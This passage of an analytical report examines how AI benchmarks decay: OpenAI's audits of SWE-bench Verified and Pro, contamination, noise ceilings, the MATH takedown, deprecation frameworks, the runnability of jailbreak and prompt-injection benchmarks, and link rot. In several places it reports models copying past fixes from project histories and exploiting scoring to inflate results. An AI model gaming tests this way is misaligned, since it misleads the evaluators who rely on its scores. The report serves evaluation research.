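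In about 49 of the 82, the tests required details that the task description didn't mention. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. In about 26 others, the tests covered extra features. For example, one task describes a single bug in the mathematics library SymPy, but its tests also check the fixes for two other bugs. The remaining 7 had various other problems.

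The 59.4% defect rate applies only to the audited tasks, which OpenAI chose because o3 struggled with them. The 82 defective tasks make up 16.4% of the full benchmark. The 362 unaudited tasks may have defects too, particularly tests that accept wrong solutions, which an audit of failures is likely to miss.

OpenAI also found contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning included the fact that the web framework Django had added it around version 4.1. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best score had risen in six months.

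To see whether other developers' models had the same problem, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task for up to 15 turns. One judge model rated how much each answer revealed, and another checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 had not given the answer away. All three models reproduced details of at least some original fixes. Gemini recited a task description and its fix when given little more than the task's ID.

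This is good evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks or their solutions. It doesn't show how much contamination raised their scores, because OpenAI published only one such exchange for each model and no count of affected tasks. Models may also have learned the fixes from the projects' own public code, such as Django's, which few developers would want to leave out of a programming model's training data.

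Contamination probably helps most on the defective tasks. A model that has memorized the original fix can reproduce the function name the tests require, while a better programmer who has never seen the fix may not guess it.

### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI, has longer tasks. OpenAI checked it for contamination before recommending it and found fewer and milder cases, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. The February announcement did not include a comparable audit of SWE-bench Pro's tests.

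The best score on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark. An automated filter examined the instructions, tests and model attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then inspected the code and ran the tests for these tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken. In a separate review, five engineers checked each flagged task and together identified 249 as broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and retracted its recommendation. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the retraction to 8 July, the day before the release of GPT-5.6 Sol.

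| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Date of OpenAI's audit | February 2026 | July 2026 |
| Tasks in the benchmark | 500 | 731 (public set) |
| Tasks reviewed by engineers | 138 that o3 often failed | 286 flagged by a filter |
| Defective tasks found | 82 | 200 (agents and researcher) or 249 (engineers) |
| Share of the whole benchmark | 16.4% | 27.4% or 34.1% |
| Best score OpenAI cites | 80.9% | 80.3% |
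| Replacement OpenAI recommended | SWE-bench Pro | None |

The defect rates of the two benchmarks aren't directly comparable, because the audits selected tasks differently. Engineers didn't review the unselected tasks in either audit, so both counts could be too low. The July audit was better at finding defects that raise scores, because it also looked for tests that let incomplete solutions pass.

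### Noise ceilings

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and the tests for 30 of them reject correct answers. A perfect model that has never seen the tasks would score 70%. This is the benchmark's noise ceiling, and a score above it no longer reflects ability. A model that scores 76% must have passed at least six defective tasks, perhaps from memory or by guessing which answers the tests accept.

Scores at or below the ceiling can also mislead. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, a model that solves 66 sound tasks and no defective ones scores 66%. A weaker model that solves 58 sound tasks and has memorized the answers to 12 defective ones scores 70% and ranks higher.

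A defect rate of about 30% would put the noise ceiling of SWE-bench Pro at roughly 70%, ten points below the best score. The real ceiling is probably a little higher, because some of the broken tasks are too lenient and a perfect model would still pass them. The engineers most often chose the label "too lenient" for about 69 tasks, or 9.4% of the benchmark. The remaining 180 or so broken tasks may reject correct solutions, which puts the ceiling at about 75%. The agents' figures give about 77%.

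The best model passed about 587 tasks, of which, by the engineers' count, at least 36 may reject correct solutions. The model could have passed those 36 from memory, but it could also have passed them through skill, since a model can sometimes infer an unstated function name from the surrounding code. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking service Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models cheated by copying solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

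A noise ceiling can make a test of dangerous capabilities understate what a model can do. If a developer plans to add safeguards once a model scores 80%, but noise in the test limits legitimate scores to 75%, even a perfect model might never trigger the safeguards. Contamination raises scores, but developers can't count on the two errors cancelling out.

### Copyright and the MATH dataset

Some benchmarks disappear because someone objects to their contents. MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems released in 2021, was a standard test of mathematical reasoning. On 2 January 2025, Art of Problem Solving (2025), a company that teaches mathematics, asked the hosting site Hugging Face to take it down. The company had compared MATH with its own online learning system and found more than 10,000 nearly identical problems. Some came from competitions that had given the company permission, and its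 staff had written the others. The company claimed all the solutions as its own work.

Hugging Face disabled access to the dataset, which a host can do without a court ruling on whether the copying was lawful. In April 2025, the old address led to a page titled *Access to this dataset has been disabled*, which still gave the reason for the removal, a description of the data and the original citation.

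The takedown soon broke other people's software. Chenxi622 (2025), in *Can't find the dataset lighteval/MATH-Hard in the huggingface*, reported on 10 January that a test from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard no longer ran because it used MATH-Hard, a subset of the most difficult problems. When T145 asked about the leaderboard in *Are no models being evaluated due to the lighteval/MATH-Hard dataset being unavailable?*, its maintainers replied that they still had access to the dataset for their own evaluations. They could therefore keep producing scores that outsiders could no longer reproduce from the official dataset.

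In February volunteers repaired the test by switching to another copy of MATH. The user HsuWanTing then ran the same model on both versions and reported in Chenxi622's thread that it scored 15.9% on the old one and 37.7% on the new one. Judging by the standard errors, the old version had about 305 algebra problems and the new one about 1,185, so the repaired test had probably stopped filtering out the easier problems. Anyone who compared a new score with an old one would have thought that models had become much better at difficult mathematics.

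Art of Problem Solving had also asked for the removal of derived datasets, but copies remained easy to find. *lighteval_MATH-Hard* was online in February 2025 with about 3,600 of the hardest problems. By April, a team at Hugging Face, the host itself, had a copy called *MATH*. Bud Ecosystem's copy, also called *MATH*, was available in July 2026. It carries the permissive MIT licence, although the copyright claim casts doubt on whether MATH's creators could grant one.

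Researchers also kept using MATH. *MATH-500*, one of the saturated tests in the study by Akhtar and colleagues, is a selection of its problems. *MegaMath* (2025) describes a training corpus whose makers removed documents that shared a run of 13 words or word pieces with any of 12 benchmarks, including MATH. Developers need a copy of the benchmark to do this, so a takedown that removed every copy would have made contamination harder to prevent.

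Makers of newer mathematics benchmarks have handled copyright in different ways. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) presents MathArena, whose makers contacted competition organisers and, at the request of several, published most of the data under a non-commercial licence. *Putnam-AXIOM* (2025), which uses problems from a university competition, relies on US fair use, arguing that it serves non-commercial research and doesn't harm the market for the problems. That argument may well succeed in court, but a host might remove the data long before a court hears it, so permission is the safer basis for a benchmark that researchers hope to use for many years.

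### Consent, offensive labels and surviving copies

Withdrawing a dataset can achieve little once copies are in circulation, as two datasets of people show. MS-Celeb-1M contained images of faces, and DukeMTMC contained video of people recorded by several cameras. Their creators withdrew both in 2019, after an investigation criticised how they had collected the data and how others were using it. Researchers had built benchmarks from both datasets, including DukeMTMC-ReID, which tests whether a system can recognise the same person in different images.

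In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) analysed 946 papers that cited MS-Celeb-1M, DukeMTMC, a third face dataset or their derivatives. In a 20% sample, they found 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 73 of DukeMTMC in papers published in 2020. If the sample was representative, the totals were about 270 and 365. They found that MS-Celeb-1M was still available from a file-sharing site and the Internet Archive. They found no copy of the original DukeMTMC, but two derived datasets still included its images.

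The creators had also done little to explain the withdrawals. Microsoft told a journalist that it had withdrawn MS-Celeb-1M because "the research challenge is over". A creator of DukeMTMC apologised for breaking an ethics board's rules, but not through any official channel. One dataset's website showed filler text, and the other's no longer loaded. A researcher who followed a citation would not have learned of the ethical objections, and Peng and colleagues think this lack of clarity contributed to the datasets' continued use.

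The creators of Tiny Images, a set of 80 million small pictures, withdrew the dataset, which had racist and misogynistic slurs among its categories. The automated collection method had taken these slurs from WordNet, a database of English words. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) quotes the creators' explanation that the dataset was too large, and the images too small, for people to check the contents by eye. If they had removed only a few categories, they still could not have vouched for the remaining images.

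Some critics of harmful datasets oppose withdrawing them. *Multimodal datasets* (2021), itself an audit of offensive material, calls retraction "often the path of least resistance". It argues that copies survive, the underlying problems remain, and outsiders lose one of the few large datasets they can inspect, while companies keep their own hidden. This is a good argument for letting researchers study a dataset under controlled access, but a weaker one for leaving it open to everyone when it consists of people's faces, because those people may object to any further use.

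### Two frameworks for deprecation

In 2022 Luccioni, Corry and colleagues proposed a standard procedure for deprecating datasets. As *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) summarises it, a deprecation notice should give the reasons, a timetable, and plans for removing the data and limiting disruption. Users should be able to appeal. After deprecation, access should usually continue only for research, legal or historical purposes, and authors should confirm before publication that they haven't used a deprecated version.

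San Joaquin and colleagues adapted this procedure to benchmarks, which they think are easier to replace than training data because developers can run a new test on an existing model. They list seven reasons for deprecation. Full deprecation ends the use of the whole benchmark, while partial deprecation repairs or removes the faulty parts and keeps the rest.

| Reason | Example or explanation | Suggested response |
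|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Scores approach the ceiling, as on MMLU | Not specified |
| Contamination | Models have memorised test items | Often partial: remove leaked items or vary them |
| Statistical bias | A model detects no anomalies but scores well because most samples are normal | Often partial: rebalance the items |
| High annotation error rate | 57% of the MMLU virology questions examined had errors | Partial or full, depending on the extent |
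| Task obsolescence | A test of reasoning gives equal weight to unscrambling words | Usually full |
| Invalidated assumptions | Finding one fact in a long text stands in for work that needs several | Usually full |
| Semantic drift | The accepted meaning of a task or label changes | Not specified |

The criteria deliberately include no thresholds and are compared to case law, in which precedents build up over time. MMLU shows why a fixed rule would be difficult. Only 6.49% of its questions had errors overall, so the virology section could be unfit for use while the rest remained acceptable for many purposes.

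The process has three steps:

1. **Assessment.** Reviewers regularly check scores, criticism in the literature and feedback from users, then decide which parts are still valid. Developers can contest a decision made by someone else, and independent experts should help review it.
2. **Reporting.** The deprecation report sets out the evidence, the affected version, a timetable and any alternatives. It also explains how to interpret old scores.
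3. **Notification.** The issuer tells important users directly and marks the benchmark as deprecated in catalogues.

San Joaquin and colleagues suggest that the EU's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models under the AI Act, should keep a list of deprecated benchmarks for safety-critical and dual-use capabilities, such as biological ones. Companies selling models in the EU would have to update their model cards within a set time after a deprecation notice. This could solve the problem of abandoned benchmarks, because the AI Office could act when no developer is left to do so.

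One of their recommendations goes further and would make using deprecated benchmarks a compliance matter, even to the point of blocking access to a model tested on them. That seems too strict, because a developer might include an old test alongside a better one so that readers can compare generations of models. A rule against misleading use would address the real problem without punishing this.

Neither framework appears to have become a binding rule. The field guide recommends the first framework as good practice. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) similarly proposes that dataset creators submit a standard deprecation report, which repositories would keep with the original description. Neither recommendation shows that conferences, hosts or regulators have changed their procedures.

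OpenAI's two announcements contain parts of such a report. Both give reasons and evidence, and the February one names an alternative. Neither includes an appeals process or detailed instructions for interpreting old scores. OpenAI also didn't offer a repaired version of SWE-bench Pro. Removing the 249 tasks the engineers identified would leave 482, and the standard error for a model that passes 80% would rise only from about 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points. Someone would still need to check the tasks the filter didn't flag, and models could still copy past solutions.

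The replacement that a deprecation report recommends also needs checking. San Joaquin and colleagues wrote a fictional deprecation report for the original SWE-bench as an example, and it advised users to switch to SWE-bench Verified. That advice was reasonable in 2025, but OpenAI stopped recommending SWE-bench Verified in 2026.

### Reasons not to retire a benchmark quickly

Retiring a benchmark interrupts the record of progress. A score of 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified can't be compared with a score of 23.3% on SWE-bench Pro to determine which of two models is better, because the tasks differ. Evaluators can preserve the record by running both the old and new benchmarks on several generations of models before dropping the old one. This costs more, but it shows how scores on the two benchmarks relate.

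A benchmark can also stay in use with a warning. The research organisation Epoch AI labels *SWE-bench Verified* "Flawed" but still evaluates models on 484 of its 500 tasks. Readers can follow progress while knowing not to take small differences in scores seriously. The record has a break in February 2026, when Epoch AI substantially upgraded the software that runs the test.

A flawed benchmark, like a saturated one, can still detect regressions, because its defects are the same in every run. A developer that deletes the old benchmark after switching to a new one loses that check.

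The replacement for a withdrawn benchmark may be no better. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro mainly because it seemed less contaminated, and discovered the extent of its other defects less than five months later. Engineers could have reviewed a random sample of 100 tasks before February. If 30% of the tasks were broken and the reviewers recognised every broken task they saw, they would have had about a 98% chance of finding more than 20.

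Developers also have a conflict of interest. San Joaquin and colleagues point out that companies have little reason to retire tests that make their models look good. They have more reason to retire tests on which their models do badly, and almost every test has flaws that could justify doing so. The published defect counts and Artificial Analysis's earlier decision support OpenAI's retraction, although its timing, just before a model release, could look self-serving.

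The choice of tasks to audit can favour one company even if the auditors are honest. Suppose models A and B each pass 80 of 100 tasks and have no failures in common. An auditor examines only A's 20 failures, finds 10 of them defective and removes those tasks. A now scores 80 out of 90, or 89%, while B scores 70 out of 90, or 78%. If B's failures also include 10 defective tasks, removing those as well would give both models 70 out of 80. Auditors can avoid this bias by reviewing a random sample of all the tasks, including those that every model passes.

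## Running the code: how many safety benchmarks still work

OpenAI could audit the two SWE-bench tests because their code still ran. Academic benchmarks often lose their maintainers when funding ends or the researchers move on, and the code may then no longer work for outsiders. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) checked whether the code still worked for 31 safety benchmarks that appeared between the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and 1 November 2024.

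Six of the benchmarks cover prompt injection, 12 cover jailbreaks and 13 cover hallucination, in which a model presents false statements as fact. The team searched two academic databases and believes it found every benchmark paper on these topics from the period. As controls, it took 382 other papers on the same topics from four curated reading lists.

### What two researchers could run

Two doctoral researchers, one junior and one senior, separately tried to run every available repository on a server with four A100 graphics processors. They followed the instructions provided, ran the example scripts, repaired what they could, and gave up on a repository after four hours. A repository counted as working if either researcher succeeded. The test took more than 220 person-hours.

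Of the benchmark papers, 87% had an accessible repository, compared with 44% of the controls. The table converts the paper's other percentages into counts.

| Topic | Papers | Accessible repository | Code ran | Ran without changes | Code never ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Jailbreaks | 12 | 9 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Hallucination | 13 | 12 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| All | 31 | 27 | 21 | 12 | 3 |

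Chu and colleagues report that only 12 of the 31 benchmarks (39%) ran without changes. Seven of the papers offered no code to run. Of the 24 that did, half ran unchanged, nine more ran after repairs and three never ran. The paper also says that 61% of the repositories need modifications, but this overstates the problem because the figure includes the seven papers without code and the three benchmarks that never ran.

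The usual causes of failure were mismatched library versions and file paths that existed only on the authors' computers. The benchmarks that worked took about two hours on average to set up and run. The agreement statistics imply that one researcher got 21 repositories to work and the other got 19, so the result depends slightly on who runs the code.

Only five papers (16%) came with a flawless installation guide. Another 14 had guides with errors or gaps, and four had guides that worked but left out version numbers, which makes them likely to fail later.

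A benchmark counted as working if its example scripts ran. The researchers didn't check whether the code reproduced the published scores, so the number of benchmarks with reproducible results could be well below 21.

Two of the 31 papers (6%) had ethical guidance in their repositories. Chu and colleagues use JailbreakBench, a widely cited test of jailbreak attacks, to show why such guidance matters. Its companion repository holds 1,803 responses from four models, 940 of them labelled as successful jailbreaks. These include phishing instructions and defamatory articles, in plain text and without a warning, although the benchmark's paper discusses the ethics. A warning would be easy to add, but would probably deter few people who intend harm. Restricting access might deter more of them, but would make it harder for other researchers to check the grader's verdicts against the responses.

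### Maintenance and citations

Benchmark authors maintain their code somewhat better than control-paper authors do. Chu and colleagues repeated each significant comparison 31 times, leaving out a different benchmark each time, to check whether the result depended on a single benchmark.

| Measure | Benchmarks compared with controls | p | Significant when one benchmark is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
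| Number of commits (saved changes) | More, medium effect | 0.001 | 31 of 31 times |
| Commits per unit of time | More, small effect | 0.010 | 31 of 31 times |
| Score from Pylint, a code checker | Higher, small effect | 0.031 | 23 of 31 times |
| Time to answer a reported problem | Shorter, small effect | 0.044 | 16 of 31 times |
| Time since the last commit | No detectable difference | 0.491 | Not applicable |

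The last row may matter most to a reader who wants to run an old benchmark. Benchmark authors make more changes, but they don't seem to make them over a longer period.

Chu and colleagues also found no significant change in runnability over the study period. The four half-year groups contained 2, 9, 16 and 3 benchmarks, so only a very large change would have shown up.

Papers with runnable code received more citations per day than papers without accessible code (p = 0.004). This doesn't show that researchers avoid broken code, because the comparison group had no accessible code and only three repositories never ran. It also doesn't show that working code attracts citations. A popular benchmark gets more bug reports, which may lead its authors to fix it, and a prominent author may bring both attention and a team with time to maintain the code. The highest h-index among a paper's authors, a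 measure of how often others cite them, correlated with citations per day at 0.71. Measures of code quality such as the Pylint score did not correlate significantly with citations.

The sample leaves out tests of dangerous capabilities and anything newer than November 2024. All 31 benchmarks appear on the curated reading lists, and less visible ones may well be in worse condition. The team found the repositories through Papers with Code, a site that linked papers to their code, so they may have missed a few.

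### How one library update breaks a benchmark

If a benchmark's code lists a library (a package of other people's code) without pinning it to a version, the installer fetches the newest one. Many benchmarks sent prompts to a model through OpenAI's library, using the command `openai.ChatCompletion.create`. Version 1.0 replaced that command with `client.chat.completions.create`. According to Microsoft's *Migrating to the OpenAI Python API library 1.x*, version 1 became the default installation on 6 November 2023. From that day, unpinned code that used the old command could fail on a new machine even though nobody had edited it.

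The resulting error message appears in *Getting API error while running a project. details mentioned*, a post on OpenAI's forum. The message lists two fixes, which are converting the code to the new commands or installing the old version, 0.28. Both are sensible, but two users who choose different fixes will be running different software.

Chu and colleagues found that 21 of the 27 repositories used this library and six had faults related to the change. Four used the old command without specifying a version. The other two mixed old and new commands, so no single version could run them. To fix these faults, one of the two researchers rewrote the calls according to OpenAI's migration guide, while the other wrote code to translate the old calls or altered the library itself. Both got working benchmarks, and anyone who used either version could truthfully report having used the original.

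The study doesn't report whether the two sets of repairs produced different scores. It cites a user's report that different versions of the library gave different responses to the same prompt with the same random seed, but this is weak evidence that the scores differed.

Still, the converted code could produce different scores from the original. Microsoft lists automatic retries after an error among the new features of version 1. Suppose a model complies with 20% of 400 harmful requests, and 10% of calls fail at first because the server is busy. The converted code would retry the failed calls and record 80 harmful answers, or 20%. Code that stays on version 0.28 might save each failed call as a blank and count it as a refusal. It would then record about 72 harmful answers, or 18%, and the model would look slightly safer. Larger differences are also possible. For example, one model scored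 more than twice as high on the MATH-Hard test after it was repaired.

OpenAI's library still causes such failures. The changelog for Inspect, UK AISI's software for running evaluations, lists a fix for a feature that failed with version 3.31 and later.

Repairs are also getting easier. The maintainers of Inspect Evals, a shared collection of benchmarks, have an AI workflow that finds a failing test, writes a fix and submits it for review. Current coding agents can easily fix wrong paths and outdated commands, so fewer benchmarks may stay broken. But if every user's agent makes its own repair, the number of slightly different copies of the same test will grow.

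### A shared copy

Users can avoid this by sharing one repaired copy. Inspect Evals offers published benchmarks rewritten to run in Inspect. AISI created it in 2024 with the London organisation Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute. It now has more than 120 evaluations, including tests of jailbreaks, hacking and scheming. Arcadia Impact managed it under contract to AISI from January 2025. According to UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), Generality Labs, a London non-profit, now maintains it.

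According to *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025), the maintainers check a new version of a benchmark by running leading models on it, and expect scores within 5% of the original's. Contributors use the full dataset when they can, but the cost often limits them to $100 or to 10–20% of the items. Differences of more than 5% are fairly common, because the original authors often leave out settings such as the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are.

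A small sample makes this a weak check. Suppose a benchmark has 400 items, a model scores 80% on the original, and the contributor tests 60 items. If the margin is five percentage points, a perfect copy would fail about 30% of the time, and a copy whose true score is five points off would pass nearly half the time.

The check also favours copies that reproduce the original's mistakes. Abbas and colleagues name buggy reference code as one of the main obstacles in their work. If the original grader marks some refusals as harmful answers, a copy with the same bug will match its scores, and a corrected copy may not. The maintainers investigate mismatches, so they may well accept the corrected copy. But they are unlikely to notice a bug that both versions share.

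### Complaints from government testers

In September 2025, six staff members at AISI and two at its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gave detailed feedback on the collection, which Arcadia Impact summarised in a request for funding. According to the summary, some evaluations crashed and others failed silently, for example because a tool was badly configured or because nobody noticed a model exploiting the scoring. Users didn't trust the implementations and repeated the quality checks themselves. They also found it hard to change a grader without editing the source code, or to run a test on hundreds of machines at once.

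Dependency updates also caused problems. When a Hugging Face library moved to version 4.0.0, some evaluations stopped working entirely. Other updates could change how a test behaved without anyone noticing.

Arcadia Impact was asking for $50,000, so it had a reason to stress unmet needs. The same request includes testimonials from AISI staff, one of whom called the collection "transformative" for the team's research. Still, the staff shortage seems real, because Arcadia Impact had asked AISI to fund the equivalent of three full-time workers and got enough for 1.2. Donors later covered the $50,000.

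On 8 May 2026, Inspect Evals stopped accepting code for new evaluations. Its *About the Register* explains that keeping all evaluations in one package had become unsustainable. If one test needs version 0.28 of a library and another needs version 1, a single installation can't satisfy both. Authors now keep new evaluations in their own repositories and register them with a short file. Each evaluation installs separately, and its authors must pin external assets such as datasets to fixed versions.

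This solves the conflicts between tests, but it loses some of the benefit of a shared copy. Most quality checks on new entries now inform users but don't block a submission. A registered test also depends on its own authors for maintenance, as do the repositories that Chu and colleagues examined.

### What the version numbers record

Every test in the main collection has a version label such as 3-A. Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning* states that the number must rise when a change could affect scores, such as a new prompt, a corrected grader or a different dataset. The letter changes when users have to call the test differently but its scores should stay the same. Scores from 3-B are therefore comparable with those from 3-A but may not be comparable with those from 4-B.

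MLE-bench, which tests whether a model can do the work of a machine-learning engineer, had two such versions in one week. In version 3-A, on 19 February 2026, the maintainers removed a competition about right whales because it was no longer available. In version 4-B, on 26 February, they raised the time limit for each item to six minutes. Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* warns that the longer limit could explain part or all of a newer model's higher score. It recommends rerunning old models on the new version or testing new models on the old one.

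Neither approach restores the missing competition. Someone who has an older score can still make it comparable by removing that competition from the average, if they kept the results for each competition.

The label doesn't always show whether scores are comparable. Inspect Evals' *StrongREJECT* records a 12 February 2026 correction to how the test chooses its grader when the user doesn't name one. Inspect Evals' *Versioning and Changelog Policy* uses what appears to be the same correction as an example and labels it 2-B, which would mean that only the interface had changed. But a different model may now grade the answers for affected users, and under the project's rules that should raise the label's number. Most users probably saw no difference, because the default grader is GPT-4o. The example may also be only illustrative.

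The StrongREJECT implementation also skips any item for which the grader's reply is invalid. If the grader declines to rate the most harmful answers, those answers drop out of the average and the model looks safer.

Under the policy, removing an evaluation is a breaking change that requires a new major version, the first number in a release. The package is at 0.30.0, so its major version is still zero. Evaluations may still have been removed, because the numbering convention lets maintainers change anything before version 1.0. After the MATH dataset was withdrawn, the maintainers kept its entry in the Inspect Evals index and added a note about the takedown notice from Art of Problem Solving.

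UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.22.0* (2026) is dated 25 September, and version 0.30.0 followed on 23 November. A citation of only "Inspect Evals, autumn 2026" could refer to any of several releases.

### Whether a corrected copy is the same benchmark

One benchmark name can refer to more than one test. UK AISI's *Evals*, a catalogue of tests that run in Inspect, lists several benchmarks twice. One version of SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, has 460 items and the other has 463. Frontier-CS, a set of computer science problems, has 238 items in one version and 172 in the other, which leaves out the research problems.

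Both versions of SWE-bench Pro have 731 tasks, but one blocks access to GitHub and to each project's change history. This prevents the copying that led Artificial Analysis to drop the benchmark. The protected version measures programming skill better, but a model that used to copy solutions would score lower on it without having become worse. Scores from the protected version therefore can't continue the old series.

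Readers can treat a corrected copy of a benchmark as the same test if the correction only replaces a broken file path, since the scores should stay the same. A correction to the grader, the items or what the model can access may change the scores, often intentionally. The copy is then a new version, even if it is closer to what the original authors intended.

Running models on both versions to measure the difference needn't be expensive. The post *every benchmark is broken* suggests releasing versions that only repair known faults, so that evaluators rerun models on the repaired tasks alone. If 30 of 500 tasks change, they rerun only 6% of the benchmark. This requires the old results for each task, and it saves nothing when a correction affects every task, as a longer time limit does. A common record format would help readers tell versions apart, and *Every Eval Ever* (2026) offers one that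 stores each score with the context needed to interpret it.

A shared copy also spreads its errors to everyone who uses it, a risk Abbas and colleagues acknowledge. For example, an AISI employee quoted by Arcadia Impact says that CAISI based its own version of the hacking test Cybench on the one in Inspect Evals. If the Inspect Evals version contained a fault, two governments could get the same wrong results and take the agreement as confirmation.

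A second, independently written implementation can reveal such faults, but only if someone compares the two with enough runs. The catalogue includes one comparison for RExBench, which tests whether AI agents can extend published research. On one task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in all three runs of the new implementation and in two of three runs of the original. If the true success rate were 80% on both, there would be three successes on either one and two on the other about 39% of the time.

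## Link surveys: how often research addresses stop working

Nobody can repair or copy a benchmark whose files have disappeared from their web address. Researchers use link surveys to measure how often this happens. They collect the web addresses in a set of papers, request each one, record whether it works, and sometimes look for older copies in a web archive such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. Mistakes at any of these steps can change the result considerably.

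### Finding the addresses

Most surveys use software to find the addresses. *URL Extraction from Scholarly Documents* (Obadage, Salsabil and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on 200 papers from the preprint site arXiv, in which annotators had found 2,338 addresses by hand. Software that read only the visible text of the PDFs recovered 24% of the addresses. Many PDFs store links in a separate layer behind the text, and reading that layer as well raised the figure to 81%. However, about 40% of the strings this method produced didn't match any address in the papers.

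Line breaks split about 18% of the addresses. An incomplete address usually fails, which makes link rot look worse than it is, but it can also hide a dead link. Cao, Dodge and colleagues (2023) found in *The Rise of Open Science* that their software cut off the part of a YouTube address that identifies the video. The shortened address still leads to YouTube, so a request could succeed even if the video was gone. They repaired 62,040 incomplete addresses before requesting any.

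Language models don't yet find addresses in papers reliably. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, found 38% of the addresses in the test by Obadage and colleagues, and 47% of those it returned weren't in the papers. For three small image-reading models, between 89% and almost 100% of the returned addresses weren't in the papers. These errors include garbled addresses as well as invented ones. Larger models may do better. Human annotators also miss things. *Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research* (2026) describes a check in which a model correctly found code in the supplements of three articles where annotators had recorded none.

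### Interpreting the replies

A web server returns a status code for each request, such as 200 for success or 404 for "not found". In August 2022, Cao and colleagues requested 289,875 addresses from arXiv papers and counted every reply other than 200 as a failure, which gave a failure rate of 16.8%.

| Reply | Addresses | Share of failures | Why the page might still exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not found (404) | 22,208 | 46% | It moved to a new address |
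| Connection error | 8,548 | 18% | The server was briefly down |
| Forbidden (403) | 4,657 | 10% | The site blocks automated requests |
| Security certificate error | 4,265 | 9% | A browser may open it after a warning |
| Timeout | 4,100 | 8% | The server was slow |
| Server error (500 or 503) | 2,844 | 6% | The fault was temporary |
| Too many requests (429) | 1,686 | 3% | The site limits how often one visitor can ask |

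If Cao and colleagues had counted only the 404 replies, their rate would have been 7.7%. Repeating the failed requests on another day and opening a sample in an ordinary browser would narrow the range between that figure and the rate they reported.

Some dead pages return code 200, which means the request succeeded. Early in 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) took thousands of web pages offline, and Frew, Nelson and Weigle traced what happened to them in a paper for Kelly and Reyes Ayala's *Proceedings of the Web Archiving and Digital Libraries (WADL) Workshop 2025*. On the agency's data site, 736 addresses redirected to the same error page, and 1,730 addresses in another part of the site redirected to a second one. Both error pages returned code 200. Cao and colleagues recorded the code of the final page after any redirect, so their method would have counted all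 of these addresses as working. It would also miscount dead addresses that redirect to a site's home page.

The CDC pages soon came back because of a court order, so a link survey would have counted them as dead only if it had checked them while they were offline.

### Checking for archived copies

A dead link does less damage if an archive has a copy of the page. For Kelly and Reyes Ayala's proceedings, Alam and Graham of the Internet Archive rechecked 5.4 million addresses from a Pew Research Center survey. About 26% were dead, but the Wayback Machine had copies of most of those, so only about 10% of the sample was missing from both the live web and the archive. The 10% figure is probably somewhat low, because Alam and Graham didn't check whether the copies showed the right content, and the archive had recently imported pages from the collection that Pew had sampled.

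An archived copy of a project's front page may also lack the files a researcher needs. In the same volume, Obadage and colleagues cite a 2025 study of more than 12,000 GitHub repositories. In that study, more than 10% had no archived version, and the archived pages were often damaged or missing source files.

### Rates for research links

The best-known figure comes from a 2014 paper by Klein and colleagues, who found that one in five scientific articles suffered from reference rot, their term for link rot and content drift together. That figure includes articles without web links, and among articles with them it was seven in ten. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure* (2026) describes the result as one fifth of links rather than articles. It also cites a study of theses in which 23% of web references had rotted.

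The most detailed survey of links to research artefacts is *Research Artifacts in Software Engineering Publications*, by Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024). They read 2,196 papers from four leading conferences, found 1,487 with links to code or data, and opened every link by hand. They found that 9.4% of the links were dead.

| Year of paper | Papers with artefacts | Dead links |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 178 | 29.8% |
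| 2018 | 186 | 22.6% |
| 2019 | 192 | 5.2% |
| 2020 | 257 | 4.3% |
| 2021 | 277 | 1.8% |
| 2022 | 397 | 4.8% |

Failure rates also varied by host. Links to temporary drives such as Dropbox failed most often (32.6%), followed by personal pages (11.8%), archival services such as Zenodo (7.1%), and GitHub (6.4%).

Authors also changed hosts over this period. The share of artefacts on personal or institutional sites and temporary drives fell from 55.6% in 2017 to 19.7% in 2022. This explains some, but not all, of the difference between old and new papers. Even if all of that 55.6% had been on temporary drives and the rest on GitHub, about 21% of the 2017 links would have been dead at the average dead-link rates for those hosts, but 29.8% were.

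Comparison with an earlier survey provides better evidence that links stop working as they age. In 2019, Timperley and colleagues, cited by Liu and colleagues, found that 5.4% of links in 2018 papers were dead. When Liu and colleagues checked 2018 papers a few years later, 22.6% of the links were dead. The two surveys cover slightly different publications, but many of the links must be the same.

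### Why GitHub and archives look alike

Links to archival services failed about as often as links to GitHub, which is surprising because archives exist to keep files permanently. Zenodo hosted none of the 2017 artefacts, 9% of those from 2021 and 16% of those from 2022. Its links were therefore mostly new and should have failed less often than GitHub's, so adjusting for age would make the archives look worse.

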